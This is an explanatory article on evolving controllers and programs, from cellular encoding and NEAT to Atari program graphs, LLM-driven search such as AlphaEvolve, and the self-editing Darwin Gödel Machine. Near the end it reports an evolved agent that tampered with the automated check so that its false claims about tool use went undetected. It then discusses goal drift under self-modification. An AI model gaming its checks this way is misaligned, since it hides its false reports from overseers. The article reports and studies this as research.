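SEQ divides a cell into two in series. The upper cell keeps the incoming links, the lower cell takes the outgoing links, and a new link joins them. PAR divides a cell into two side by side, each with a copy of every link. RAISE adds 1 to the cell's threshold, and NEGATE sets the weight of the cell's second incoming link to −1. WAIT does nothing for one step, and END turns the cell into a finished unit.

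| Step | Instructions | Network afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | x₁, x₂ → A → y |
| 1 | A: SEQ | x₁, x₂ → A → B → y |
| 2 | A: PAR; B: WAIT | x₁, x₂ → A1 → B; x₁, x₂ → A2 → B; B → y |
| 3 | A1: END; A2: RAISE; B: NEGATE | Same links; A2 has threshold 1, and A2 → B has weight −1 |
| 4 | A2: END; B: END | Finished |

A1 outputs 1 if at least one input is on. A2 outputs 1 only if both are on. B subtracts A2's signal from A1's, so the network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. This function is called exclusive or, and no single threshold unit can compute it.

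Gruau's full language also had an instruction that sent a cell back to the start of the program, with a counter to limit the repeats. One short program could then describe a family of networks. Gruau evolved such a program for parity, which means determining whether an odd number of inputs are on, and it could grow a network for any number of inputs.

A person can read the growth program as a recipe for making two stages and then splitting the upper one. But the recipe describes how the network was built, and working out what the network does required going through the finished units one by one. The effect of an instruction also depends on the instructions before it. If the first instruction were PAR instead of SEQ, B would be connected to the inputs instead of to A1 and A2. NEGATE would then reverse the effect of x₂, even though B's own branch was the same. For a network of hundreds of units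 with feedback between them, the recipe might still fit on a page while nobody could predict the network's behaviour from it.

### Balancing two poles

A standard test for evolved networks is a cart carrying two hinged poles, one a metre long and the other 10 centimetres. The network has to keep both upright by pushing the cart left or right. In the hard version, it receives the cart's position and the two angles but no velocities, so it needs internal feedback to compute them from successive readings.

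Gruau, Darrell Whitley and Larry Pyeatt solved this version with cellular encoding in 1996. A successful network had to balance the poles for 100,000 time steps and then balance them from at least 200 of 625 other starting positions. The researchers also added a penalty for constant motion, because a network could otherwise keep the poles up by shaking the cart rapidly back and forth.

Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen used the same test in 2002 for NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies). Each individual in NEAT is a list of units and connections rather than a program tree. The population starts with networks that connect the inputs directly to the outputs, and mutations then add a unit or a connection. Every new connection receives a serial number, which lets crossover line up the matching parts of two differently shaped networks. Networks compete mainly with others of similar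 structure, so a new unit has time to become useful before selection can remove it.

NEAT needed 33,184 evaluations on average, about 25 times fewer than the 840,000 for cellular encoding. The resulting networks were about equally robust. NEAT's solved 286 of the 625 starting positions, and cellular encoding's solved 300. The two systems differed in population size (1,000 for NEAT and 16,384 for cellular encoding) and in how they selected and varied the networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoding. The task also suits NEAT because a handful of units is enough to solve it, which leaves little repeated structure for a growth program to exploit.

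Stanley and colleagues later returned to indirect descriptions with HyperNEAT, in which NEAT evolves a small network that calculates the weight between two units in a much larger network from their positions.

### Evolving the learning procedure

Evolution set the weights of the networks above. A more ambitious search would evolve the procedure a network uses to learn its weights from examples. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried this at Google in *AutoML-Zero*, with 65 operations typically learned by the end of high school, such as addition, sines and matrix products. They excluded derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

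Each candidate consisted of three lists of instructions, called Setup, Predict and Learn, which shared a small memory. The software ran Setup once. Then, for each training example, it ran Predict, which had access only to the input, followed by Learn, which also had access to the correct answer. It scored the candidate by running Predict on fresh examples. The search started with empty programs, then repeatedly copied the best of ten randomly chosen candidates, usually with a mutation, and discarded the oldest. The team left out crossover because it did not help in early trials.

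Good learning procedures are very rare in this language. Random search found only one acceptable program in ten million for the simple task of fitting a straight line, even though the team had fixed the program lengths and supplied only the necessary operations. Evolution was five times as efficient on that problem, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

In a further experiment, the variety of the fitness cases determined whether the search produced a memorised answer or a learning procedure. The examples came from small "teacher" networks with random weights. The team again fixed the program lengths and allowed only operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. When every example came from one teacher, the search produced a program with that teacher's weights written in as constants. With up to 100 teachers, no single set of constants could work, and the search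 instead produced backpropagation, the standard method of calculating from a network's error how to adjust the weights in each layer.

The main experiments lifted most of these restrictions. Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations and vary in length. The task was to tell apart two classes of small photographs. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved procedure did better on unseen pairs of classes than a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. After further tuning, the best one classified 84.06% of test images correctly, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear method. It too calculated a correct gradient, even though no operation in its language took derivatives. It also added noise to its inputs, scaled the gradient to a fixed length, and made its predictions with the sum of the weights from all the training steps.

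Each of these experiments used 10,000 processor cores, usually for five days, or about 137 years of work for a single core. The gain over a simple network was less than two percentage points. The language could not express convolution, the operation behind most successful image networks of the time, so the result shows that such a search is possible but not a practical way to get a better image classifier.

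The code of the best procedure took considerable work to make readable. Real and colleagues used software to delete instructions that could not affect the output, then removed pieces one at a time to see which mattered. Removing the summed weights lowered accuracy by 4.11 percentage points, while removing an instruction that took the sine of the error hardly changed it.

Reading the code also showed that some evolved procedures set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, equal to the length of a certain vector. That length happened to be a good value on the search tasks but not on larger images, where accuracy could drop dramatically until someone found the line and replaced it with a constant. The logarithm in Keane and colleagues' industrial controller similarly suited the plants in the fitness cases but failed outside them. Even when a learning procedure is fully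 understood, nobody has explained the weights of the network it trains.

### Decision programs that bid for control

A tangled program graph does not use a neural network. Kelly and Heywood (2017) introduced the method in *Emergent Tangled Graph Representations for Atari Game Playing Agents* to play games on the Atari 2600, a 1977 console that many researchers use as a test bed. The agent receives the screen and the score and sends back joystick positions.

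The software divides the screen into a grid of 42 by 32 tiles and describes each tile by a number from 0 to 255. The policy consists of teams of short programs. Each program does some arithmetic on a few of the 1,344 tile numbers and returns a result called a bid. The program with the highest bid in the team leads either to a joystick position or to another team, where the bidding starts again on the same screen. A decision never visits the same team twice, and every team has at least one program that leads to a joystick position, so the process always ends in an action.

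The following example is invented but follows these rules. Tile 100 has the value 8, tile 700 has 64 and tile 900 has 1.

| Team | Program | Bid | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | tile 700 − tile 100 | 56 | Team 2 |
| Root | tile 100 + tile 100 | 16 | Left |
| Root | cos(tile 900) | 0.54 | Fire |
| Team 2 | ln(tile 700) | 4.2 | Right |
| Team 2 | tile 100 − tile 900 | 7 | Up and fire |

The root team's highest bid is 56, which leads to Team 2, where the highest bid is 7, so the agent moves up and fires. Anyone with a calculator can check this decision. But a tile's number is a code for which of eight colours appear in it. The values 64 and 8 each stand for a single colour, so 64 − 8 subtracts one colour's label from another's. A person can therefore follow every step without understanding why the result is a sensible reason to fire.

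Evolution starts with separate teams of two to five programs. In each generation the software deletes half of the root teams, the ones where decisions begin, and replaces them with mutated copies of the survivors. Larger graphs form when a mutation redirects a program from a joystick position to an existing team. The software scores only whole policies, because if programs competed individually, one that always made a huge bid could take over every decision.

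Kelly and Heywood tested the method on 20 games and compared it with deep Q-network (DQN), DeepMind's 2015 game player, which used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network from rewards. The evolved graphs scored higher than DQN in 15 games and higher than a professional human tester in seven. However, these were the 20 games in which DQN had fallen short of human level, so the selection favoured the evolved graphs. Some of the wins were also small compared with the variation in scores between plays of the same game. In Alien, for example, the graph averaged 3,383 points with a spread of 1,364, and DQN averaged 3,069 with a spread of 1,093.

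The difference in size is much clearer. The evolved policies executed from 116 instructions per decision in Double Dunk to 1,036 in Ms. Pac-Man, whereas DQN used more than 800,000 weights for every decision. The instruction counts exclude converting the screen into tiles, which examines roughly 17,000 pixels per frame, but the total is still far below DQN's. Evolving the policies was slower, with each run using a single processor core for up to two weeks and completing only a few hundred generations in some games.

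The Ms. Pac-Man policy contained 111 teams. Each decision follows a single path through them, so a person could check one in an afternoon. To understand the whole policy, they would need to know which screens lead down which paths, and that is not obvious from the graph.

In a follow-up, *Multi-Task Learning in Atari Video Games with Emergent Tangled Program Graphs*, Kelly and Heywood (2017) report a single policy that plays three games and matches or exceeds separately trained DQNs in each. They chose the games from those in which their method had already done at least as well as DQN. Kelly and Heywood (2018) extend the claim to five games, with solutions that run on a laptop.

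### Forty nodes against a deep network

In *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018) used Cartesian genetic programming, which stores a program as a graph of numbered nodes. Their programs had 40 nodes, many of them unconnected, and took the red, green and blue layers of the raw screen as input. The functions included averages, comparisons and operations on whole images. Each possible action had one output, and the agent took the action with the largest value. Each generation consisted of nine mutated copies of the current best program, and a copy replaced that program if it scored at least as well.

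The table gives scores from their comparison. The deep learning column shows the best of five neural agents, all successors or rivals to DQN.

| Game | Human | Deep learning | Tangled graph | Cartesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,736 | 40,835 | | 57,400 |
| Asteroids | 13,157 | 5,093 | 3,051 | 9,412 |
| Centipede | 11,963 | 4,881 | 34,732 | 24,708 |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 2,930 | 8,144 | 782 |
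| Seaquest | 20,182 | 39,097 | 1,368 | 724 |
| Space Invaders | 1,652 | 23,846 | | 1,001 |
| Breakout | 31.8 | 766.8 | | 13.2 |

Cartesian programs had the best score of any artificial player in eight games and tied for the best in another. In many others, such as Breakout and Space Invaders, they were far behind. The scores come from different papers, with different methods for averaging scores and starting games, so small gaps mean little.

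Wilson and colleagues believed their method was much faster to train than the alternatives but had not measured the difference. Their settings suggest it did not need much less practice. A run allowed 10,000 evaluations of up to five minutes of play each, or at most about 35 days of game time, while DQN trained on about 38 days. Any time saved would have come mainly from faster calculations and from games that ended early.

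The programs were small enough to read, and some were very crude. In Kung-Fu Master, the agent mostly repeated a crouching punch, which it usually chose based on the average brightness of one colour layer. One of the researchers tried the tactic by hand and scored better than when playing normally. An early Centipede player ignored the screen. Its only active output was "down, left and fire", which sent it to a safe corner where it kept shooting. Later versions dodged approaching enemies and then mostly went back to the corner.

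The Centipede programs scored far higher than all five deep learning agents, but the program graph of the early player showed that it was not reacting to anything. An investigator studying a neural policy would have had to suspect this and test for it, for example by blanking the screen. The evolved player for Boxing, which trapped its opponent against the ropes, was harder to understand because it reacted to the opponent's movements.

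### Evolved and neural policies since then

Neural agents soon far outscored the evolved programs on Atari. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 exceeded the human benchmark in all 57 standard games, using tens of billions of frames of play for the hardest ones. Those games include Montezuma's Revenge, where both the tangled graphs and the Cartesian programs had scored zero.

Work on evolved policies has moved towards continuous actions, such as the force at each joint of a robot. Ordinary tangled graphs can't produce these because they pick from a fixed list of actions. In *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026), the path through the graph ends instead at a group of programs, one for each part of the action, and their outputs become the action values. Evolution first produces these groups as separate behaviours and then evolves the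 graph that determines when to use each one.

Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, credit recent graph-based methods with producing small, interpretable policies for continuous control, but they chose an alternative to genetic programming for their own 14 games. They argue that in many of these games every program in a random population may score zero, which gives selection no basis for choosing among them. They also expect evolved programs to fill up with dead code, which would make the policies hard to read. Their system tests short programs exhaustively, and it works best when a language model supplies the overall structure.

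Explicit programs are also a small part of research on understandable agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024. It lists 54 whose policies are understandable because of their form. Only three of these papers, including one by Wilson and colleagues, use programs as policies.

### Why gradients won for large networks

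The main advantage of gradient training is that it gets more information from each trial. Evolutionary search uses only the trial's score, whereas backpropagation computes the direction in which to adjust every weight, with about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

For a small step, the gradient gives the direction of fastest improvement. In a network with n weights, a random step of the same length typically changes the score by only about 1/√n as much, and half of all random steps make it worse. With ten weights, this fraction is about a third, so trial and error works well, as it did for the two poles. With a million weights, the fraction is a thousandth. Even the best of 100,000 random steps, the number of programs in Keane and colleagues' population, would improve the score by only about 0.4% as much as one gradient step.

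This gap is narrower in games, because a game can't be differentiated like a formula. Deep reinforcement learning has to make noisy estimates of the gradient from samples of play. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and Uber evolved only the weights of networks like DQN's and got scores competitive with those of gradient-trained agents. OpenAI's version needed three to ten times as much game experience as the gradient method it matched, but it was easy to spread over many processors. Evolution uses only the total score from a game, whereas a gradient method can learn from individual moves.

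Evolution is still useful where there is no useful gradient. In the example of the bidding teams, the root bids were 56 and 16. Changing either bid slightly does not change the winner, so the action stays the same and the derivative of the score is zero. A choice such as whether to add a team or which tile to read has no derivative. Researchers have found ways around some of these obstacles. Since 2018, for example, they have chosen between possible network layers by training a weighted mixture of them and keeping the one with the largest weight. This works when the alternatives can run side by side and their outputs can be blended, which is harder to arrange for a program with branches and a variable number of parts.

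Evolved programs may also suit small devices. At 60 decisions a second, the Ms. Pac-Man policy would execute about 62,000 instructions a second, plus about a million pixel readings to prepare the screen, which a cheap microcontroller can handle. A network with 800,000 weights would need about 48 million multiplications a second. *Gegelati* (2020) presents a lightweight software library for tangled program graphs, and *Tangled Program Graphs as an alternative to DRL-based control algorithms for UAVs* (2024) proposes them for drones. But DQN's designers were not trying to make it small, and engineers can shrink neural networks considerably after training. A fair test would compare an evolved program with a network compressed to run on the same chip.

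## Language models as the source of new program variants

In LLM-driven evolutionary search, a large language model writes the new program variants, while the computer still runs, scores and selects them. In the cart example, only two of the sixteen possible crossovers improved on the better parent, because crossover joins pieces of code without regard to what they do. A language model can make better-informed edits because its training text includes many controllers that people wrote. When a prompt contains a controller that acts like a spring and leaves the cart swinging back and forth, the model is likely to add a braking term.

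### Prompts in place of crossover

A person starts the search by supplying a description of the task, a starting program and an evaluator, which is the code that runs and scores each candidate. The software then puts a few of the better programs into a prompt and asks the model for an improved version. For the cart, the prompt might look like this:

```
"""Return the force that brings the cart to rest at x = 0.
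A lower ITAE is better."""

def policy_v0(x, v):    # ITAE 50.0
    return -2.0 * v

def policy_v1(x, v):    # ITAE 33.6
    return -x

def policy_v2(x, v):    # improved version of policy_v1
```

The model writes the body of the last function. If it writes −x − 2v, it produces the same child as the crossover did. The evaluator runs the new program, the database stores it with its score of 3.0, and later prompts can include it. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) use a similar layout in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*. They point out that the model may mix the two programs, change one of them or write something entirely new, so one prompt can replace both crossover and mutation.

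If every prompt contained the two highest-scoring programs, the search would soon produce only variations of one idea. Many systems therefore divide the database into separate populations, called islands, and draw the programs for each prompt from a single island. Another method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell. A short program can then survive even if a longer one scores higher. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists both methods among those that Google's AlphaEvolve uses to balance diversity against score.

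The designer no longer needs a function set or patched operations such as protected division. The language model can write ordinary Python, with loops and comments, and the software discards any program that crashes. But each variant takes much longer to produce. Bosio and colleagues' model took tens of seconds to write a batch of programs, and most of the searches below tested at most a few thousand candidates, compared with 21.8 million in Keane and colleagues' controller run.

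### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and a scheduling rule

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, established the method. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three points lie on a line. People wrote a program that built a cap set by adding points in order of priority, and the language model rewrote only the function that calculated each point's priority. In eight dimensions, the search found a cap set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record.

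A computer can check every triple of points in a cap set, so the result is certain even if nobody understands the program that produced it. A controller's score gives no such certainty, because it covers only the situations in the simulation.

AlphaEvolve extended the method from single functions to whole files of code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes using two Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one to make more considered suggestions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the system in terms of genetic programming, with a generator that mutates some of the better programs and an evaluator, usually written by the user, that acts as the fitness function. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

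One of its products is a kind of controller. Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines, and AlphaEvolve found a rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. According to Google DeepMind, by May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The figure is Google's own. The white paper on AlphaEvolve prints the rule, which fits on one line:

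score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the processing power the job needs as a fraction of what the machine has free, and m is the same fraction for memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. The sum c/m + m/c is smallest, at 2, when the two fractions are equal, so the rule favours machines whose free resources have the same proportions as the job's needs. Among equally well-matched machines, the c + m term favours the one with the most room.

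Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so both fractions are 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 16 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c is 0.125, m is 0.5 and the score is about −4.9. The rule picks A, which then has exactly enough room for another job of the same size. On B, two of these jobs would use up the memory and leave 12 processors that no job could use.

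Google DeepMind gave four reasons for valuing the rule's readable code: interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment. The white paper cites these as reasons for choosing the rule over one from deep reinforcement learning. Engineers can work out in advance how the rule will rank any two machines, but they can't derive the 0.7% saving from the formula, because the saving depends on the mix of jobs.

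Google offered AlphaEvolve as a private preview in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). It became generally available on 9 July 2026, to all Google Cloud customers according to Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*. A customer supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator. The customer's own computers run the candidates and send back the scores (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Google's announcement contains many customer success stories, including a 10.4% improvement in warehouse routing, but these are selected testimonials without published comparisons. In the same announcement, an engineering director at the software company JetBrains says that engineers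 still own the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

### Writing the structure and tuning the numbers

Language models are better at choosing the form of a controller than at choosing its constants, so Bosio and colleagues used a numerical search to set the constants. Their software replaces every number in a new program with a parameter, then makes 100 rounds of random changes to the parameters and keeps the changes that raise the score. The database treats programs that differ only in their numbers as the same program, so the prompts concentrate on differences in structure.

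The experiments used a small language model with 7 billion parameters on two graphics cards. Runs with and without tuning had the same amount of time. All five tasks were simulated, and the highest possible score was 1,000.

| Task | Without tuning | With tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 533 | 591 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Two-legged runner | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged walker | 62 | 181 |
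| Unitree A1 robot, walking backwards | 34 | 153 |

For the last three tasks, a score of 100 corresponds to an average speed of one metre per second. The simulated Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot, sped up from about 0.3 to 1.5 metres per second. Tuning helped most on the robots with the most joints, where the model had to estimate the most numbers. Bosio and colleagues did not train neural policies for comparison, so the experiment shows that tuning helps but not how the programs compare with neural networks.

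The best programs were all shorter than 35 lines, though tuning left some odd code behind. The ball-and-cup policy has two if-statements that compare an absolute value with a negative number. Both conditions are always true, so the checks have no effect and a person could delete them.

Gumin and colleagues' system for game characters divides the work in a similar way, with its exhaustive search in place of the numerical one.

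### Telling the model why a program failed

A score of −150 on a landing task does not show whether the craft tipped over or came down too fast. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters to know how the craft failed, using Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a policy reads eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. The paper compared three ways of prompting GPT-4o, each with about 45 calls to the model and five separate runs.

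The FunSearch-style prompt, which presents programs in order from worse to better, produced policies with an average reward of 9. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), which uses five kinds of instruction for creating and altering programs, reached 6. The third method, EvoEngineer, also supplied the model with statistics from the test landings, an analysis of failures and hints about the task, and reached 67. People provided the hints, so the comparison does not separate the value of feedback from that of expert advice.

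Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, isolated the effect of feedback more cleanly. Their system, MLES, extends EoH mainly by also giving the model images of what the parent policy did. Some prompts are for finding the policy's failures in the images and correcting them, others are for adjusting important constants, and two more are for generating new strategies. MLES started from the same initial programs as EoH and used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, with 2,000 calls per run.

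On unfamiliar tracks in Car Racing, where the policy steers from raw images, MLES scored 96 out of 100 and EoH scored 79. On unfamiliar Lunar Lander starts, MLES scored 0.82 and EoH scored 0.78, where a score above 1 means a successful landing every time. Removing either kind of image-based prompt lowered MLES's training scores by 6% to 14%. Removing either kind of new-strategy prompt lowered them by about 10% in Car Racing but made almost no difference in Lunar Lander.

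The starting program also mattered. When Hu and colleagues withheld it, GPT-4o-mini needed all 2,000 calls to reach 0.67 on the Lunar Lander training cases, barely better than the withheld program's 0.63. The newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.01 without a starting program. Some of a search's apparent success can therefore come from the program a person supplied or from a better model.

### Comparisons with neural policies

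Both groups compared their programs with neural networks trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard deep reinforcement learning method.

| Test | Evolved program | PPO network |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues: Lunar Lander, average reward | 144 | 214 |
| Guo and colleagues: Lunar Lander, successful landings | 70% | 60% |
| Hu and colleagues: Lunar Lander, unfamiliar starts | 0.82 | 0.85 |
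| Hu and colleagues: Car Racing, unfamiliar tracks | 96.4 | 94.5 |

Guo and colleagues extended EvoEngineer to about 200 model calls, which used roughly as many simulation steps as PPO's one million. The best result was a 59-line program with separate rules for high, middle and low altitudes. They emphasise its higher success rate but report no spread across runs for that result. If the rates come from the same ten landings used to score the programs, 70% and 60% differ by only one landing.

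The failures also appear to have been severe. A landing counted as successful if its reward was at least 200, so the 70% that succeeded contributed at least 140 to the average of 143.6. The other 30% therefore averaged 12 at most. PPO's failures could have been near misses, since its overall average was above the success threshold. Guo and colleagues say that the evolved policies tended either to succeed decisively or to fail completely. For a real vehicle, how badly it fails could matter more than a small difference in the success rate.

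Hu and colleagues' programs beat PPO on the Lunar Lander cases used for training, 1.09 to 1.03, but fell behind on unfamiliar ones. The programs' score dropped by 25% between the two sets, and PPO's by 18%. The search had scored programs on only five starting situations, so they could easily have overfitted to those. In Car Racing, PPO was slightly ahead on the training tracks but slightly behind on new ones.

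### Coding agents and fluid flows

The broadest comparison, *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026), covers 13 simulated fluid-flow problems, such as reducing the drag on a cylinder with small jets. It used a coding agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files over many hours) rather than breeding a population of programs. The agent wrote a controller, tested it, read the results and revised it, while a ledger recorded every attempt, including the failures. Each search had the same number of simulation steps as the neural network training it was compared with, but this budget did not include the language model's own computing.

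The agent's controllers scored higher than the best neural policy on eight problems, equalled it on two and scored lower on three. In one turbulent channel, the explicit controller cut drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the best neural policy. In the cylinder problem, the explicit controller scored −0.12, below the 0.00 scored by a network trained with the soft actor-critic method (SAC). When Garnier and colleagues ran the cylinder simulation for five times its usual length, the PPO policy became unstable, but the explicit controller and the SAC network remained stable. The instability was therefore not a general weakness of neural policies.

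One of the controllers suppresses waves in a thin film of liquid flowing down a surface. For each jet, it reads the flow just upstream and calculates four quantities: the average μ, the slope s, the curvature κ and the last reading ℓ. It combines them into one description of the wave:

σ = μ − 0.585s + 0.922κ − 0.228ℓ

It then sets the jet using the value of σ from 11 steps earlier, with a gain of −0.348, and smooths the result. The delay gives the wave time to travel from the sensors to the jet. This is a delayed proportional controller that acts on the shape of a wave. Garnier and colleagues call the curvature term dominant, although the average has the larger coefficient.

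When the researchers increased the number of jets from five to ten, the agent kept this structure and changed a few constants. The delay went from 11 steps to 8, and the gain from 0.348 to 0.28. An engineer can review such a change line by line, which would be impossible after retraining a network. But the controllers needed more work to transfer. The cylinder controller scored −0.62 when they moved it unchanged to a faster flow regime, and reached 0.24 only after further search.

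The agent found a worse controller with measurements from the whole flow around the cylinder than with the standard sensors. The choice of model also made a large difference. On a normalised scale where 1 corresponds to the best neural policy, OpenAI's Codex averaged 1.13 and Google's Gemini 0.50 on seven of the problems under identical rules.

### How much selection contributes

Nearly all the variants produced by random crossover are useless, so genetic programming relies heavily on selection to find the good ones. It is less clear that evolution is necessary when a language model writes the variants. Asking the model for hundreds of programs and keeping the best might work as well.

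Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this with two simple methods in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Random sampling sends the model the same request repeatedly. Sequential sampling adds some earlier programs to the prompt, chosen at random from those that ran without errors, so it has inheritance without selection by score. Both methods use the scores to pick a winner at the end.

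The researchers compared random sampling and sequential sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had $20 for model calls. Random sampling equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. On ten programming contest problems, with 50 programs for each method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. One of the three researchers works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve.

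Human choices outside the search had larger effects. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for a circle-packing problem contains expert advice, such as placing circles at corners and edges. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. On another problem, all the methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large.

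For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary systems. Each run had 100 steps, but the typical winning program was only four to six generations from the starting program, so most of the steps went into branches that did not produce the winner. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

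The researchers also took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned their constants with a standard optimiser, using only 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the run's final winner. Much of the later evolution had therefore done work that a numerical tuner can do faster. Soltoggio's retuned PID controller pointed to the same problem with one of the early evolved controllers, and Bosio and colleagues' hybrid is a practical response to it.

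Some evidence also favours selection. In the AlphaEvolve white paper, the full system did better on both tasks tested than a version that always returns to the same starting program. Gideoni and colleagues' comparison includes the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the gap can't be attributed to selection alone. But it does suggest that on some problems, a few hundred independent attempts are unlikely to match a long series of improvements.

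The most likely explanation is that people had already done much of the selecting when they wrote, corrected and published the code in the model's training data. For familiar kinds of problem, the model can then produce a good program within a few samples, so choosing parents by score adds little. None of these comparisons involved a feedback controller. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the reward rose from 67 to 144 when they increased the number of calls from 45 to 200, but they did not check whether 200 independent attempts would have done as well.

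Selection can even do harm when the score is a poor measure of program quality. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 of the programming contest runs on hidden test cases. In two of the four systems, improvements on the visible cases did not carry over to the hidden ones for at least 30% of the problems.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In all the systems above, people wrote the search software and the search could not change it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published in May 2025, evolves the programs that make the next round of edits. Each individual is a coding agent that combines a fixed language model with an evolving scaffold, the code that gives the model instructions and tools.

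To produce a child, the system selects a parent and gives a language model the record of a task that the parent failed. The model suggests an improvement, and the parent then makes the change to a copy of its own code. If the copy still runs and can still edit code, the system tests it on programming problems and adds it to an archive. The archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones. Each agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to:

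1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the fraction of test problems the agent solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the problems and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves a fifth and has no children gets 0.05, so the search returns to it about half as often. Keeping weaker agents in the search matters because some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a search that discarded all such agents would have lost that lineage.

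Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included more precise editing tools and a step that generated several solutions and chose among them. The team tried a version without the archive, which always built on the latest agent, and one in which the original agent made all the edits. Both did worse, so the archive and the self-editing each seem to have helped.

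Part of such a gain can come from luck, because a search that tests many agents tends to keep those that happened to do well. Gideoni and colleagues found this in systems that design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions. When they retested the winners more thoroughly, the scores fell, and ShinkaEvolve had no clear advantage over random sampling. On new questions, a handmade scaffold that took the most common of several answers beat all the scaffolds from the original searches. Luck can't explain all of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench, because the score came from 200 tasks and so has a standard error of only about 3.5 percentage points. But luck could explain many of the individual steps, so a small rise in score from parent to child is weak evidence that the edit improved the agent.

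In a separate experiment, the team tried to evolve agents that would stop falsely claiming to have used their tools. One variant got a perfect score by interfering with the information that the automatic check relied on. It still made false claims, but the check no longer detected them. The researchers found this by examining the agent's code and its recorded ancestry. They ran all the agents in isolated environments and kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents outside the agents' control.

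### Whether a goal survives self-modification

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that directed evolution was the wrong way to build a system that modifies itself. Selection acts on behaviour in tests, and many different goals can produce the same test behaviour. A variant whose goal has shifted slightly can therefore pass and then write the next variant. Nothing in the process keeps the original goal constant across versions. Yudkowsky wanted a system that would keep a precisely defined goal through every rewrite.

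If each rewrite has a 1% chance of changing the goal unnoticed, the chance that the goal survives 100 rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Human evolution is a common example of how selection can produce goals that differ from what was selected for. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who want many other things and use contraception.

The machine that gave Zhang and colleagues' system half of its name was meant to avoid such drift. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. It starts with a utility function u, which defines its goal, and with axioms describing its hardware, its surroundings and its own code. It searches for proofs while it works, and makes a rewrite only after proving that:

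expected u if it makes the rewrite now > expected u if it keeps searching

The machine evaluates every change against its present goal, including changes to the goal itself. A rewrite that would make the machine pursue something else normally fails this test, because it would lead to less of what u currently measures.

Nobody has built a Gödel machine that makes substantial improvements to itself. Its axioms would have to describe the world well enough to support proofs about what a rewrite would do, and some useful rewrites can't be proved useful. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that a consistent system of this kind also cannot generally prove that everything it proves is true, so it has difficulty justifying a successor that relies on the same methods of proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids these problems by testing rewrites instead of requiring proofs, which makes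 it practical but removes the guarantee that each rewrite is an improvement.

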